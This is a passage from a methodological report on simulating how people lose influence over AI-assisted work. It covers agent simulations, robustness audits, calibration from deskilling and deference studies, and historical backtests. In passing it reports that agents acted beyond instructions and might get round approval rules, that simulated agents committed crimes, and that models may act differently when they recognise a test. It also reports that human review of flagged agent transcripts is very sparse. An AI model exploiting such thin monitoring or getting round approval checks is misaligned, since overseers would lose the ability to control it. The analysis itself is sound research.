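*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) comes closer to testing a defence. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish per round. In half the runs they could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and in the other half they could only talk. Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight language models with five seeds each.

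When fish were plentiful, the right to make laws raised the share of communities that finished without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3.5% of the time, but that figure rises to 21% after correcting for the six such comparisons the study made, so the evidence of a benefit is suggestive at best. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the right to make laws raised the share only from 0% to 2.5%. Adding a shared reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5%.

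Rehm's agents represent AI systems, and their laws protected them from starvation rather than from losing influence. But in a follow-up experiment that applies directly to approval rules, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove a member. The law passed 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the member, and 55% of the time when the removal came later and the preview showed no effects. Reviewers' decisions in the purchasing company may similarly depend on how the form presents the order.

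### Five simulated towns

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) reports on Emergence World, a project in which the start-up Emergence AI ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days. Each town had ten agents, more than 40 locations, and laws against theft and deception. The town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no crime and kept its whole population. The town run by Grok 4.1 Fast recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes, while GPT-5-mini agents committed two but lasted only seven days because they neglected their own survival. A mixture of models ran the fifth town, which had the most disagreement.

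Emergence World ran each of its five conditions only once, which is too few runs to show that the choice of model alone separates stable government from collapse, although Zeng and colleagues cite it for that claim. The ten agents in a town don't count as ten tests, because they share the same history, and one early theft might have set off the rest. If a condition's only town survives, the failure rate for that condition could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. Even if 30 out of 30 runs survived, the upper limit would still be about 10%.

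The large differences make it plausible that the model matters and justify repeating the experiment. So far, Emergence World supports only the claim that such outcomes are possible in this simulator. Its agents represent AI systems. Every town had the same laws and voting system, so the experiment didn't test whether either acted as a defence. The peace in the Claude town doesn't show that its institutions worked well, because agents there cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, which could reflect good proposals or a reluctance to object.

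### When agents stand for people

The evidence a simulation needs depends on whom its agents represent. MiniCorp's chief executive, played by GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected 29% of proposals about restocking and logistics and 13% of those about quality problems. This is direct evidence of how the model behaves in that role. If a designer used the same agent to represent a human overseer, the figures would mean little until someone compared them with real executives' decisions. For example, a tired person may approve the fiftieth form of the day by reflex, but a language model doesn't get tired unless the designer finds a way to simulate fatigue.

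Convincing conversation between AI agents isn't enough to justify using them in place of people. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that many different ways of making decisions can produce equally plausible text, and that a model may fill gaps in a prompt with a stereotype. They also argue that human behaviour often depends less on what others say than on what institutions permit and reward, so a simulation made only of conversations can attribute behaviour to people when their surroundings caused it.

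Agents can also reach the same average as people by a different process. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 764 people with 800 agents running Llama-3.3-70B. Participants chose among nine locations, where higher rewards came with a greater risk of attack by a predator. They played first alone, then in pairs, with each pair's location halfway between its members' choices.

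In both populations, partners moved towards each other. People adjusted strongly when they were far apart and also responded to their partner's latest move. Agents adjusted only about a fifth as much to the distance and showed no detectable response to the latest move. The more cautious agent also moved further towards its partner than the bolder one did, whereas among people the bolder partner moved further.

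This could make a test of a defence misleading. Suppose a real reviewer and a manager usually compromise because each gives way when the other does. A simulated pair might reach the same compromise because each concedes a fixed amount. If a new rule then forbids managers to change their orders, the real reviewer may stop conceding, while the simulated reviewer keeps conceding the same amount.

The agents were also too uniform, a problem Wu and colleagues also found in other simulations. Without personality descriptions, the agents' risk preferences averaged 0.65 with a spread of 0.19, while people's averaged 0.74 with a spread of 0.33. If both followed a bell curve, about 5% of people but only 1% of agents would score below 0.2, which indicates extreme caution. An office of 20 people would have one such person on average, while a simulated office of the same size would usually have none.

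Okada and colleagues widened the spread of agents' choices by telling them to be cautious, neutral or bold. When agents chose locations alone, the standard deviation rose from 0.70 to 1.89, past the human figure of 1.36. Personality descriptions can therefore add variety, but how much depends on the designer. The study used only one language model, so the effect may differ in size or direction with others.

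### Why some researchers find these simulations promising

Several researchers think the method is worth pursuing despite these problems. Zeng and colleagues point out that a company's archive records only the decisions it made, whereas a simulation can replay the same week with a different decision. Chupilkin values being able to change one rule while holding preferences and information fixed, at low cost and with a complete record that others can inspect.

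Agents also do things nobody asked for. In MiniCorp, the listings agent noticed which search phrases led to sales and rewrote a charger's title to include them. Weekly sales then rose from 91 to 189 units. An agent that can find this tactic might also find a way around an approval rule.

There is also some evidence that agents can stand in for people. Zeng and colleagues cite research that based agents on two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents reproduced the participants' survey answers about 85% as consistently as the participants did when asked again. But survey answers are much easier to imitate than a year of purchase reviews under a new rule.

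Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, respond to critics who would use these simulations only to suggest hypotheses. They argue that a conclusion deserves more weight if it survives reasonable changes to the simulation, though still less weight than evidence from people. They accept that every empirical method is sensitive to some choices, but argue that other fields have developed ways to deal with this and that simulations with language models need their own.

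### How to audit a simulation

A robustness audit repeats a simulation with changes that shouldn't matter and reports how often the conclusion survives. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) show why this is necessary in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. Two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers described the same strategic personality in prose, as a list or as a table, and ran each version 30 times. With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 98.2% with the prose description and 23.0% with the list.

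They also changed the wording of the game's instructions and the format of the agents' memory. The largest differences in cooperation, in percentage points, were:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the personality | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the instructions | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the memory | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

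Chance could explain both of the smaller Gemini figures and the effects of memory format in Claude and DeepSeek. The wording test is harder to interpret than the others because one version described the game in moral terms, which might affect real people too.

Testing agents one at a time wouldn't have shown how interaction changes the effect of prompt format. When GPT-5.2 played against simple programmed opponents, rewriting its personality description from prose to a list shifted cooperation by an average of 27.1 points, far less than when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. With DeepSeek, interaction between agents made the shift smaller.

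For the purchasing company, an audit could go as follows:

1. Write down the claim and what would count as its survival, for example that the approval rule cuts failures by at least 10 percentage points.
2. Run at least 30 pairs of companies with different seeds, to see how much the result varies by chance.
3. Rewrite the prompts in at least two other ways that keep their meaning.
4. Repeat the test with language models from different developers.
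5. Change the format and length of the agents' memory, and the order in which agents act.
6. Report the result for every version, including those in which the claim fails.

Combining three wordings, three models, two kinds of memory and two turn orders gives 36 versions. With 30 pairs of company runs per version, the audit needs 2,160 runs. If that is too expensive, Ye and colleagues suggest concentrating on the choices most likely to affect the claim and stating which ones remain untested. They expect the most thorough audits from studies that recommend policies.

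Some versions can fall short by chance even if the rule works equally well in all of them. Suppose the rule's true effect is 15 points in all 36 versions, and companies vary as much as in the earlier 100-company example. With 30 pairs per version, about ten estimates would still fall below 10 points, and one or two would show the rule doing harm. With 400 pairs per version, fewer than one would fall below 10 points on average. A designer who can't run that many pairs should look for a pattern in the failures. Ten failures scattered across the versions could be chance, but if all 12 versions using one language model fall short, the conclusion probably depends on the model.

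Some changes should affect the result. If the approval rule fails when reviewers have half as much time, the company learns when to use it. Ye and colleagues call this kind of result scope-limited. They call a result implementation-sensitive if, for example, the rule fails when the designer replaces prose with bullet points, and such a simulation isn't yet evidence about approval rules. Turn order could belong to either category. Whether the reviewer sees an order before or after the manager's explanation is a real feature of an office, but when two agents act at the same time, which one the program calls first is an implementation detail.

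Audit results can also be unstable. Both papers by Ye and colleagues include a simulated social network of 100 agents and use GPT-5.2. In the paper calling for audits, showing agents more posts made them interact more with like-minded agents, while changing how often they were active had no significant effect. In the *Butterfly Effect* paper, the activity rate had a significant effect and the number of posts shown did not. Differences in the code or the settings compared might explain this. A choice that looks harmless in one version of a simulation may matter in the next, so the designer should repeat the audit after any substantial change.

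A result can pass an audit even if the agents are inaccurate stand-ins for people. Language models learn from similar text, and if they all portray reviewers as more conscientious than real ones, the approval rule could succeed in all 36 versions and fail in an actual office. Models might also behave differently because they recognise a test, or reproduce a past event because its outcome was in their training data. Rewording the prompts may not expose any of these errors. To check the simulated reviewers, the designer needs records of how many orders real staff read and how many mistakes they catch.

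## Setting the model's rates from observed behaviour

The two-equation example uses three invented rates: a 15% yearly loss of skill under full delegation, a steady handover of 5% a year and a coupling strength k of 0.5. The designer has to replace these with measured rates before drawing any conclusions about a real company.

The company's own records would be the best source for these rates. The company could plant errors in a few orders every quarter and log how long reviewers spend on each form. A designer without such records has to use studies of other people, and the closest published ones cover doctors, chatbot users and AI developers. None of them measures exactly what the model needs, so the designer has to consider what each study counted.

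### How fast people lose skill

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that helps doctors detect growths. Doctors still did some examinations without it, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare unaided performance before and after its introduction. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews their results. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found a cancer or an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

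*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill this way. It notes that the study didn't randomise the two periods, so the season, the mix of patients or a longer trend could explain the fall. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking and had too few examinations to analyse its 19 doctors individually. The result also depends on the measure, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost the same before (0.062) and after (0.063). A designer who calibrated a model on that figure would conclude that doctors had lost no skill.

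*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI system in a Norwegian trial. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they had the system, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% afterwards. Less experienced doctors found such growths more often while they had the system, but neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse once they stopped using it.

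Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured them, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Both groups might also have changed a habit rather than lost knowledge. Zhou, and Pedersen and colleagues, cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the AI system was on. A doctor could correct such a habit within weeks.

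The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss. It is an average over all the doctors' work after the AI system was gone, so it could hide an early dip followed by recovery. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could hide a loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). A true value of 0.8 would fit both studies, although they counted different growths.

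For the purchasing company, these studies support a range from no lasting loss of skill to rapid loss. They don't measure whether a reviewer who works well unaided will also notice that the AI system is wrong and be willing to overrule it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats knowledge of the task as a precondition for stepping in when automation fails, but adds that experts also rely on AI too much, especially on work slightly outside their speciality. A buyer of office supplies who has to approve a server contract may therefore review it worse than a test on office supplies would suggest.

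### How readily people defer

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of people deferring to AI in ordinary use. Four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations. A stronger one rated each of the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand moral judgements to the AI, or hand over actions that depend on personal values.

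The most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had written and regretting it. The researchers think both figures are probably lower bounds, because people rarely return to tell a chatbot that they regret its advice.

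The ratings are good enough to find patterns but not to estimate a rate this small accurately. On a test set, over 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but an error of one level can still confuse "moderate" with "severe". If the rating model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%.

The study is a poor source for the chance that an employee accepts an AI recommendation without question. It found that users commonly accepted Claude's scripts and plans and seldom pushed back, but it examined this only in conversations already rated moderate or severe, so the method had selected people who deferred. The rates for work aren't a good substitute. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software development, but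 this doesn't mean that programmers check more. The ratings ignore low-stakes technical tasks, so someone who accepts a thousand lines of code unread might not count.

To study change over time, the researchers used a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The increase also appeared within individual high-risk topics, so a change in topics can't explain all of it. However, the people who give ratings may also have changed. As Claude makes fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so other conversations make up more of the sample. A designer who based a growth rate on this trend might therefore be modelling changes in who rates conversations rather than changes in risk.

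Users also gave the risky conversations more thumbs up than average. Modellers would therefore need other evidence to assume that people stop relying on an AI system once it starts to mislead them.

### How much people hand over, and how much they check

The fastest-moving figures on delegation come from AI companies reporting on themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collects several of them. Anthropic used its own models to rate its research and development work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It reports that the share led by AI rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was rated at or above the level at which AI does large pieces under close human direction.

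People at these companies check very little of what the agents do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. Human reviewers therefore see roughly one transcript in a million. This figure covers only monitoring for harmful behaviour, not other kinds of review. It also doesn't show how many transcripts a person could read carefully in a week or how many bad ones they would catch, and a model of the approval rule depends on both.

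The developers of Atria Dawn, an AI model for scientific research and engineering, recorded their own work in more detail. *Atria Dawn* (2026) analyses 769 tasks from 56 participants. For each task, the participants reported who had proposed the options and who had chosen between them. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals and 85.5% of those about methods. In the agents' logs from the same project, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 among 22 participants between 7 August and 4 September 2026.

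The team argues that the rising ratio doesn't show growing autonomy, because each human judgement now leads to more agent actions. That's a fair reading, but who makes the final choice isn't a measure of human influence either. In 55.4% of decisions about methods, the AI proposed the option and a person selected it. Similarly, a buyer who picks one of three suppliers from the AI system's shortlist makes the final choice, but only among options the AI selected. The team worries that each decision rests on more agent work than one person can inspect closely, and many of its researchers had switched off the agents' requests for permission so that long runs wouldn't stall.

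A designer looking for a delegated share could therefore take almost any number from these sources. AI made under 10% of final choices at Atria Dawn, led 26% of the work at Anthropic, and produced nearly all of its transcripts without a human reading them. The delegated share depends on human deliberation, which none of these figures measures. A designer who has to use one of them should change the model's definition of a decision to match it.

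### Converting rates to the same units

A model needs each rate per time step, while a study reports a change over whatever period its researchers observed. If people lose the same fraction of their skill in every period, the conversion is:

loss over n periods = 1 − (1 − loss in one period)ⁿ

A loss of 10% a month becomes 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% a year. Adding the monthly losses would give 120%, which is impossible.

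The formula is correct only if the loss really does continue at the same rate. In the Polish study, doctors' detection rate fell to 22.4 ÷ 28.4 = 79% of its earlier level in about three months. Four such periods would leave 39%, a yearly loss of 61%. Doctors with an average of 28 years' experience would then find a growth in only 11% of examinations after one year with AI. The same two measurements fit several other curves:

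| Assumption | Loss after one year |
|---|---|
| Doctors lose the same fraction every three months | 61% |
| The same, counting from the day the AI system arrived | 86% |
| Detection drops once, then stays level | 21% |
| Doctors adjust and recover fully | 0% |

The second row is higher because 22.4% is an average over the three months after the AI system arrived. If skill fell steadily throughout, it would have started above that average and ended well below it. Sampling error widens the range further. Under the first assumption, the confidence interval for the fall gives a yearly loss of about 21% to 84%.

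AI's share of work should be projected with a curve that can't exceed 100%. Suppose AI led exactly 1% of Anthropic's work in February. If AI takes over the same fraction of the remaining work in the next six months as it did in the last six, its share will reach 45%. If it gains the same number of percentage points, its share will reach 51%. If the odds multiply by the same factor, as they do on an S-shaped curve, its share will reach 92%. The two-equation example assumes that AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining work. Under that assumption, the index implies a rate of 44% a year, compared with the 5% invented for the example. A purchasing office has no reason to move as fast as a company that builds AI, so 44% is better used as an extreme case than as an estimate.

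Extrapolating growth in a count can give implausible values even sooner. If the growth rate recorded over four weeks continued, the Atria Dawn developers would go from 11 agent actions per prompt to about 2.6 million within a year.

*Who's in Charge?* reports severe cases in 0.076% of conversations, but a model of people needs a rate per person. Someone who has five conversations a day has 1,825 a year. If each carries an independent risk of 0.076%, the chance of at least one severe case within the year is 75%. If the same few people account for nearly all the severe cases, the chance for everyone else is close to zero. The study examined conversations one at a time, without following users, so its results fit either possibility.

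### Fitting the model step by step

Once the data are in the right units, the designer can calibrate the model. The procedure is much the same for two equations and for a company of language-model agents:

1. Choose summary statistics, which are the few features of the data that the model should reproduce.
2. Pick values for the unknown parameters and run the simulation, repeating it if chance affects the result.
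3. Measure the distance between the simulated statistics and the real ones.
4. Repeat with many other values, and keep every set that comes close enough.
5. Set "close enough" wide enough to allow for errors in the data and in the model.

The summary statistics should change with the parameters being estimated. A count of signed forms, for example, would not help estimate how fast reviewers lose skill, because the count would be the same whether they lost it quickly or slowly.

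Suppose an invented company checks a random sample of 400 decisions and finds a delegated share D of 0.48 after two years. After five years, a second sample gives 0.67. The designer trusts the 0.15 for skill loss but doesn't know the steady handover or the coupling strength k. Four attempts might look like this:

| Steady handover | k | D after 2 years | D after 5 years | Largest distance from data |
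|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.459 | 0.536 | 0.134 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.669 | 0.004 |
| 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.668 | 0.020 |
| 0.112 | 0 | 0.527 | 0.669 | 0.047 |

The first attempt clearly fails. What happens to the other three depends on the method.

The method of simulated moments searches for the set of parameters with the smallest distance, usually giving more weight to statistics measured more precisely. Of these four, it would choose the second. It works well when the data can determine the parameters, and it needs at least as many statistics as unknowns. However, it returns only one set, even when others fit almost as well.

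In approximate Bayesian computation, the designer chooses a range of plausible parameter values, draws thousands of sets from it, simulates each one and keeps all those whose results fall within a chosen distance of the data. The kept sets show roughly how likely different values are, given the data and the starting range. A limit of 0.03 keeps the second and third attempts, and a limit of 0.05 also keeps the fourth. Because the method tests only values in the starting range, a designer who allowed only values of k above 0.1 would never discover that an uncoupled model also fits.

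History matching works in the opposite direction, by discarding parameter sets that are implausibly far from the data. It scores each set as:

distance from the data ÷ √(sampling variance + model-error variance)

A sample of 400 decisions gives a standard error of about 0.025. If the designer thinks a perfectly calibrated model would still miss by about 0.02, the formula's denominator is 0.032. The first attempt then scores 4.2 and the fourth scores 1.5. Analysts often reject attempts that score above 3, so the first drops out, but the data don't rule out the fourth.

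The allowance for model error matters because no two-equation model can reproduce a real company exactly. Without it, calibration distorts the parameters to compensate for whatever the model leaves out. If experienced staff retired in year four, for instance, the fitted k would rise to account for the extra delegation. The designer can estimate the allowance by adding something the model normally omits, such as staff turnover, and measuring how far D moves. If history matching rejects every parameter set, either the model's structure is wrong or the allowance is too small.

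History matching also suits simulations that take a lot of computation. The designer can simulate a few hundred companies of language-model agents and fit a simple statistical approximation, called an emulator, that predicts the results for other settings. The designer then uses the emulator to rule out most settings quickly and runs the full simulation on those that remain. The emulator's prediction error should be included as a third variance in the history-matching formula.

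### Combining biased and overlapping sources

Real companies often have staff surveys and computer logs instead of clean samples. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking* (Ahmad, 2026) uses simulated organisations to study how to combine the two when surveys are biased and some logs are missing. The method estimates the survey's bias along with the organisation's true capability. In the simulation, its typical error was 0.126, compared with 0.145 for a moving average. Ahmad had no real organisation whose true capability was known, so the result shows only that the method works when its main assumptions hold.

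The method needs a measure of skill that doesn't depend on self-ratings. If staff rate their own review skill at 0.8, they might be right, or their skill might be 0.6 and they might always overrate themselves by 0.2. Both explanations predict the same survey answers, however many surveys are run. Ahmad avoids this problem by assuming that the logs measure capability on a fixed scale. In the purchasing company, the share of planted errors that staff catch could provide that scale, because the designer knows how many there are to find.

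Two sources can also share errors. In Ahmad's simulation, one log has a typical error of 0.30 and another 0.40. If their errors were independent, combining them would cut the error to 0.24. With the correlation of 0.65 that he used, it falls only to 0.297, so the second log adds almost nothing. Two dashboards that both count clicks on the approval form would have this problem, and treating them as independent evidence would make the calibration look more certain than it is.

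Missing data can mislead in a similar way. If reviewers stop filling in the log during their busiest weeks, the remaining records come from the weeks when they had time to read the orders. The calibrated model, and any test of the approval rule that uses it, would then overestimate how much they can review.

### Different models that fit the same data

Equifinality is the situation in which different models or parameters fit the same data but imply different things. The last attempt in the calibration table is an example. It has no coupling at all, yet it reaches the same delegated share after five years as the coupled model, and the two never differ by more than about 0.05 along the way. They disagree about what the defences do. Each figure below is the reduction in D after five years:

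| Model | Compulsory practice | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Handover 0.05, k = 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| Handover 0.08, k = 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.085 |
| Handover 0.112, k = 0 | 0 | 0.119 |

Practice again reduces D only where there is coupling, while the approval rule works more than twice as well without it.

More precise records might not show which model is right. With enough data, the designer would notice that delegation rises too fast in the first two years of the uncoupled model with a constant handover rate. But suppose the AI system also improves every year, so that staff hand over 5% of their remaining decisions in the first year, 8% in the second and about 17% by the fifth. An uncoupled model with those rates matches the coupled one exactly, yet it still predicts that practice has no effect and that the approval rule has an effect of 0.119. Annual skill tests wouldn't help much either,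 because people who delegate more lose more skill in both models. Skill falls to 0.684 in the coupled model and to 0.666 in the uncoupled one with a constant handover rate.

The designer should therefore test the defences in every surviving model. Sometimes this is enough to make a decision. Here, the approval rule is only slightly worse than practice in one model and much better in the other two, so a company that cared only about the delegated share, and could afford just one defence, could choose the rule without knowing which model is right. If the rule cost five times as much as practice, the choice would depend on k.

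An experiment could then measure k by introducing compulsory practice in half of the company's offices, chosen at random, and comparing delegation between the two halves. A one-year trial would show no effect even if the coupling were real, because practice makes no difference to D in the first year of the coupled model. It lowers D by less than 0.01 after two years and by about 0.02 after three.

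It would be faster to change skill abruptly. After three years, staff in the coupled model have lost about 18% of their skill and still make 47% of decisions themselves. The company could give half of its offices, again chosen at random, intensive training that restores their full skill. If k is 0.5, the trained offices would hand over 5% of their remaining decisions in the following year and the others about 14%. This would leave a gap in D of about 0.043. If there is no coupling, the gap would be zero, even if the AI system is improving, because it improves for both groups. The result also gives an estimate of k:

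k = gap in D ÷ (skill regained × fraction of decisions still made by people)

Here that is 0.043 ÷ (0.183 × 0.467) = 0.5. If every decision were independent, the company would need to check about 2,100 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. People in the same office share habits, so it would need to check more, spread over many offices.

The training must change only skill. If the trainers also warned staff about the AI system's mistakes, delegation could fall because staff had become suspicious of the system. The other offices should therefore take a course of the same length on an unrelated subject, with the same trainers and no discussion of AI. The company should also test everyone's skill before and after, because if the training didn't raise skill, the company couldn't infer anything about k from finding no gap in delegation.

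## Checking the model against historical cases

The purchasing company can test for coupling by retraining staff in half of its offices. Nobody can run that experiment on a government or a national economy, so a designer working at that scale has to use historical cases. In a backtest, the designer gives the model the starting conditions of a past case and compares its prediction with what happened next. No society has yet lost its influence to AI, so each available case is only a partial match, resembling one pathway. States that depend on oil revenue are relevant to political accountability, automated welfare decisions to failed human review, and outsourcing to the loss of in-house skill.

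### Designing the backtest

The designer should choose cases by a rule written down before anyone looks at the outcomes, such as "every national welfare agency that automated debt recovery between 2010 and 2020". Well-known automation scandals would be a biased sample, because a case becomes a scandal only if something went wrong and somebody found out. A model that always predicted disaster would be right about all of them, so the rule must also include cases where people kept their influence or won it back.

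Researchers then have to code the cases by turning documents into numbers the model can use, such as a score from 0 to 4 for how easily people could appeal. Coders who know that the model predicts a loss may read ambiguous evidence as a loss, so they shouldn't see its output. Hindsight bias is harder to remove, because a coder who knows how a case ended may decide that its safeguards were weak all along. It helps to have one person score the starting conditions, using only documents written at the time, and another score the outcome.

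The designer calibrates the model on some of the cases and uses it to predict the rest. All the years of one country belong in the same group. Kuwait in 1985 closely resembles Kuwait in 1984, so predicting one after calibrating on the other is a weak test. A separate test can hold back the most recent years of every case to check whether the relationships in the model still hold. Held-back cases can be used only once, because they become calibration data if the designer studies the errors and adjusts the model.

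The predictions also need to beat a simple baseline, such as "nothing will change". Suppose people kept their influence in 16 of 20 held-back cases. Predicting no change gets 16 right. A model that predicts five losses, three of them real, gets 17 right, only one more. But the model found three of the four losses, while the baseline found none. Picking five cases at random would find at least three of the losses only about 3% of the time. Whether this is worth two false alarms depends on the purpose of the test, so the designer should also choose how to score the predictions in advance.

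### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with rentier states assumes that oil income makes governments less accountable to their citizens. Ross (2001) tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. After he controlled for income, religion and earlier politics, states that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later. For countries where these exports were about 45% of GDP, such as Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, he estimated a loss of 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10.

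Ross also tested whether taxation explained oil's effect. When he controlled for the share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect shrank by 17%. Taxation may explain part of the effect, but spending on patronage or police could explain more. A designer who attributed the whole effect to lost taxation would make that link about six times too strong.

Even the overall effect is in dispute. In Ross's own results, allowing for location on the Arabian Peninsula cut the estimate by about 60%. He also reports in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect when he used fixed effects. This method compares each country with itself over time, because countries with oil may differ from others in lasting ways unrelated to oil. However, political systems change slowly, so 27 years may be too short for the method to detect an effect.

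Haber and Menaldo (2011) raised the same objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* and assembled data going back to 1800. They found no evidence that resource wealth makes countries less democratic. They classed 45 of 53 states that relied on resources as helped or unaffected, since most had eventually become more democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed those data and argued that both sides were partly right. They found no strong effect before the late 1970s and a large one afterwards. Oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as fast. Their reply also exposes a flaw in the count of 53 states, because the count includes no states without resources. Oil states did become slightly more democratic, but the rest of the world became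 much more so.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenue that foreign companies had kept. Ross was defending his own earlier finding, and researchers can easily find a break in data they have already seen. But their result holds for any break year from 1982 to 1990, and the nationalisations give an independent reason to expect a break. If Andersen and Ross are right, a model should track who receives the profits from AI, because a country could have many AI companies whose profits never reach its government.

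The comparison with oil is weakest for established democracies. Most of this research examines whether oil keeps authoritarian governments in power, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about governments that already answer to their people. Norway's fuel exports were 13.5% of GDP in 1995, more than Iran's 12% in 1983, and Ross notes that large oil discoveries had no discernible anti-democratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. A fair set of cases has to include all three countries, and a model in which resource revenue erodes every democracy would get them wrong.

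The same study shows why "no change" is a hard baseline to beat. When Ross used data from one year earlier instead of five, a country's previous democracy score almost determined its current one, with a coefficient of 0.894. A model can therefore predict next year's scores very accurately without any information about oil, taxes or AI. Predicting the change over ten years would be a better test.

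### Automated welfare decisions

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme was used to find welfare recipients who seemed to have under-reported their income. It took people's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although their entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight. For example, someone who earned A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then claimed benefits for sixteen, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. The government could then demand money that this person didn't owe. Officials had previously investigated mismatches between tax records and reported income, but under Robodebt recipients had to prove the debt wrong.

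Australia's royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 on how objections had failed to stop it. Tribunal members ruled against income averaging from 2017, but the department neither appealed nor changed the method. The government kept relying solely on averaging until November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court case that it then conceded.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a risk-scoring system helped select applications for officials to check. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the tax authority then reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small errors, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. People took part at every stage, with officials handling the files and judges hearing the appeals, but the highest administrative court accepted the rule until 2019. A parliamentary committee condemned the affair in its December 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the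 government resigned the following month.

A useful outcome to backtest is the time between the first authoritative objection and the end of the practice, which in Australia was more than two years. In both countries, internal review failed, and pressure from lawyers, journalists, politicians and eventually the courts ended the practice. A simulation containing only officials and software would predict that neither scheme ever stopped. The designer therefore has to include outside challengers and check that they don't succeed in every simulated case.

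These cases provide little evidence about people losing skill. Robodebt removed human checks on purpose, and in the Netherlands much of the harm came from people applying a harsh rule. The technology was also simple enough for outsiders to understand once they had the details, but a more capable AI system might not be. Because governments hold inquiries after a failure has come to light, the two cases can show how review fails but not how often. To estimate the failure rate, the designer would need data on agencies that automated similar decisions without a scandal, including any whose errors nobody noticed at first.

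### Outsourced work

When a public body pays a contractor to run its computers or its purchasing, its own staff stop practising those skills, much as they would if AI did the work. Some bodies later take the work back, so outsourcing could also provide cases of recovery. Skill is hard to measure, though. Contract values and staff numbers show that work has moved, but they don't measure whether an office can still judge a bid, which depends on how much practice its staff get and whether its best buyers stay.

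A usable case needs a measure of staff skill that is comparable before the contract, during it and after the work returns in-house, such as the number of planted errors that staff find in a set of supplier bids. The designer also needs data from similar bodies that never outsourced, because skill might have declined everywhere. Even a well-measured case would probably make recovery look too easy, because a public body that takes work back can hire the contractor's staff. If AI had done the work for twenty years, there might be no skilled people to hire.

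### When a projection's assumptions don't come true

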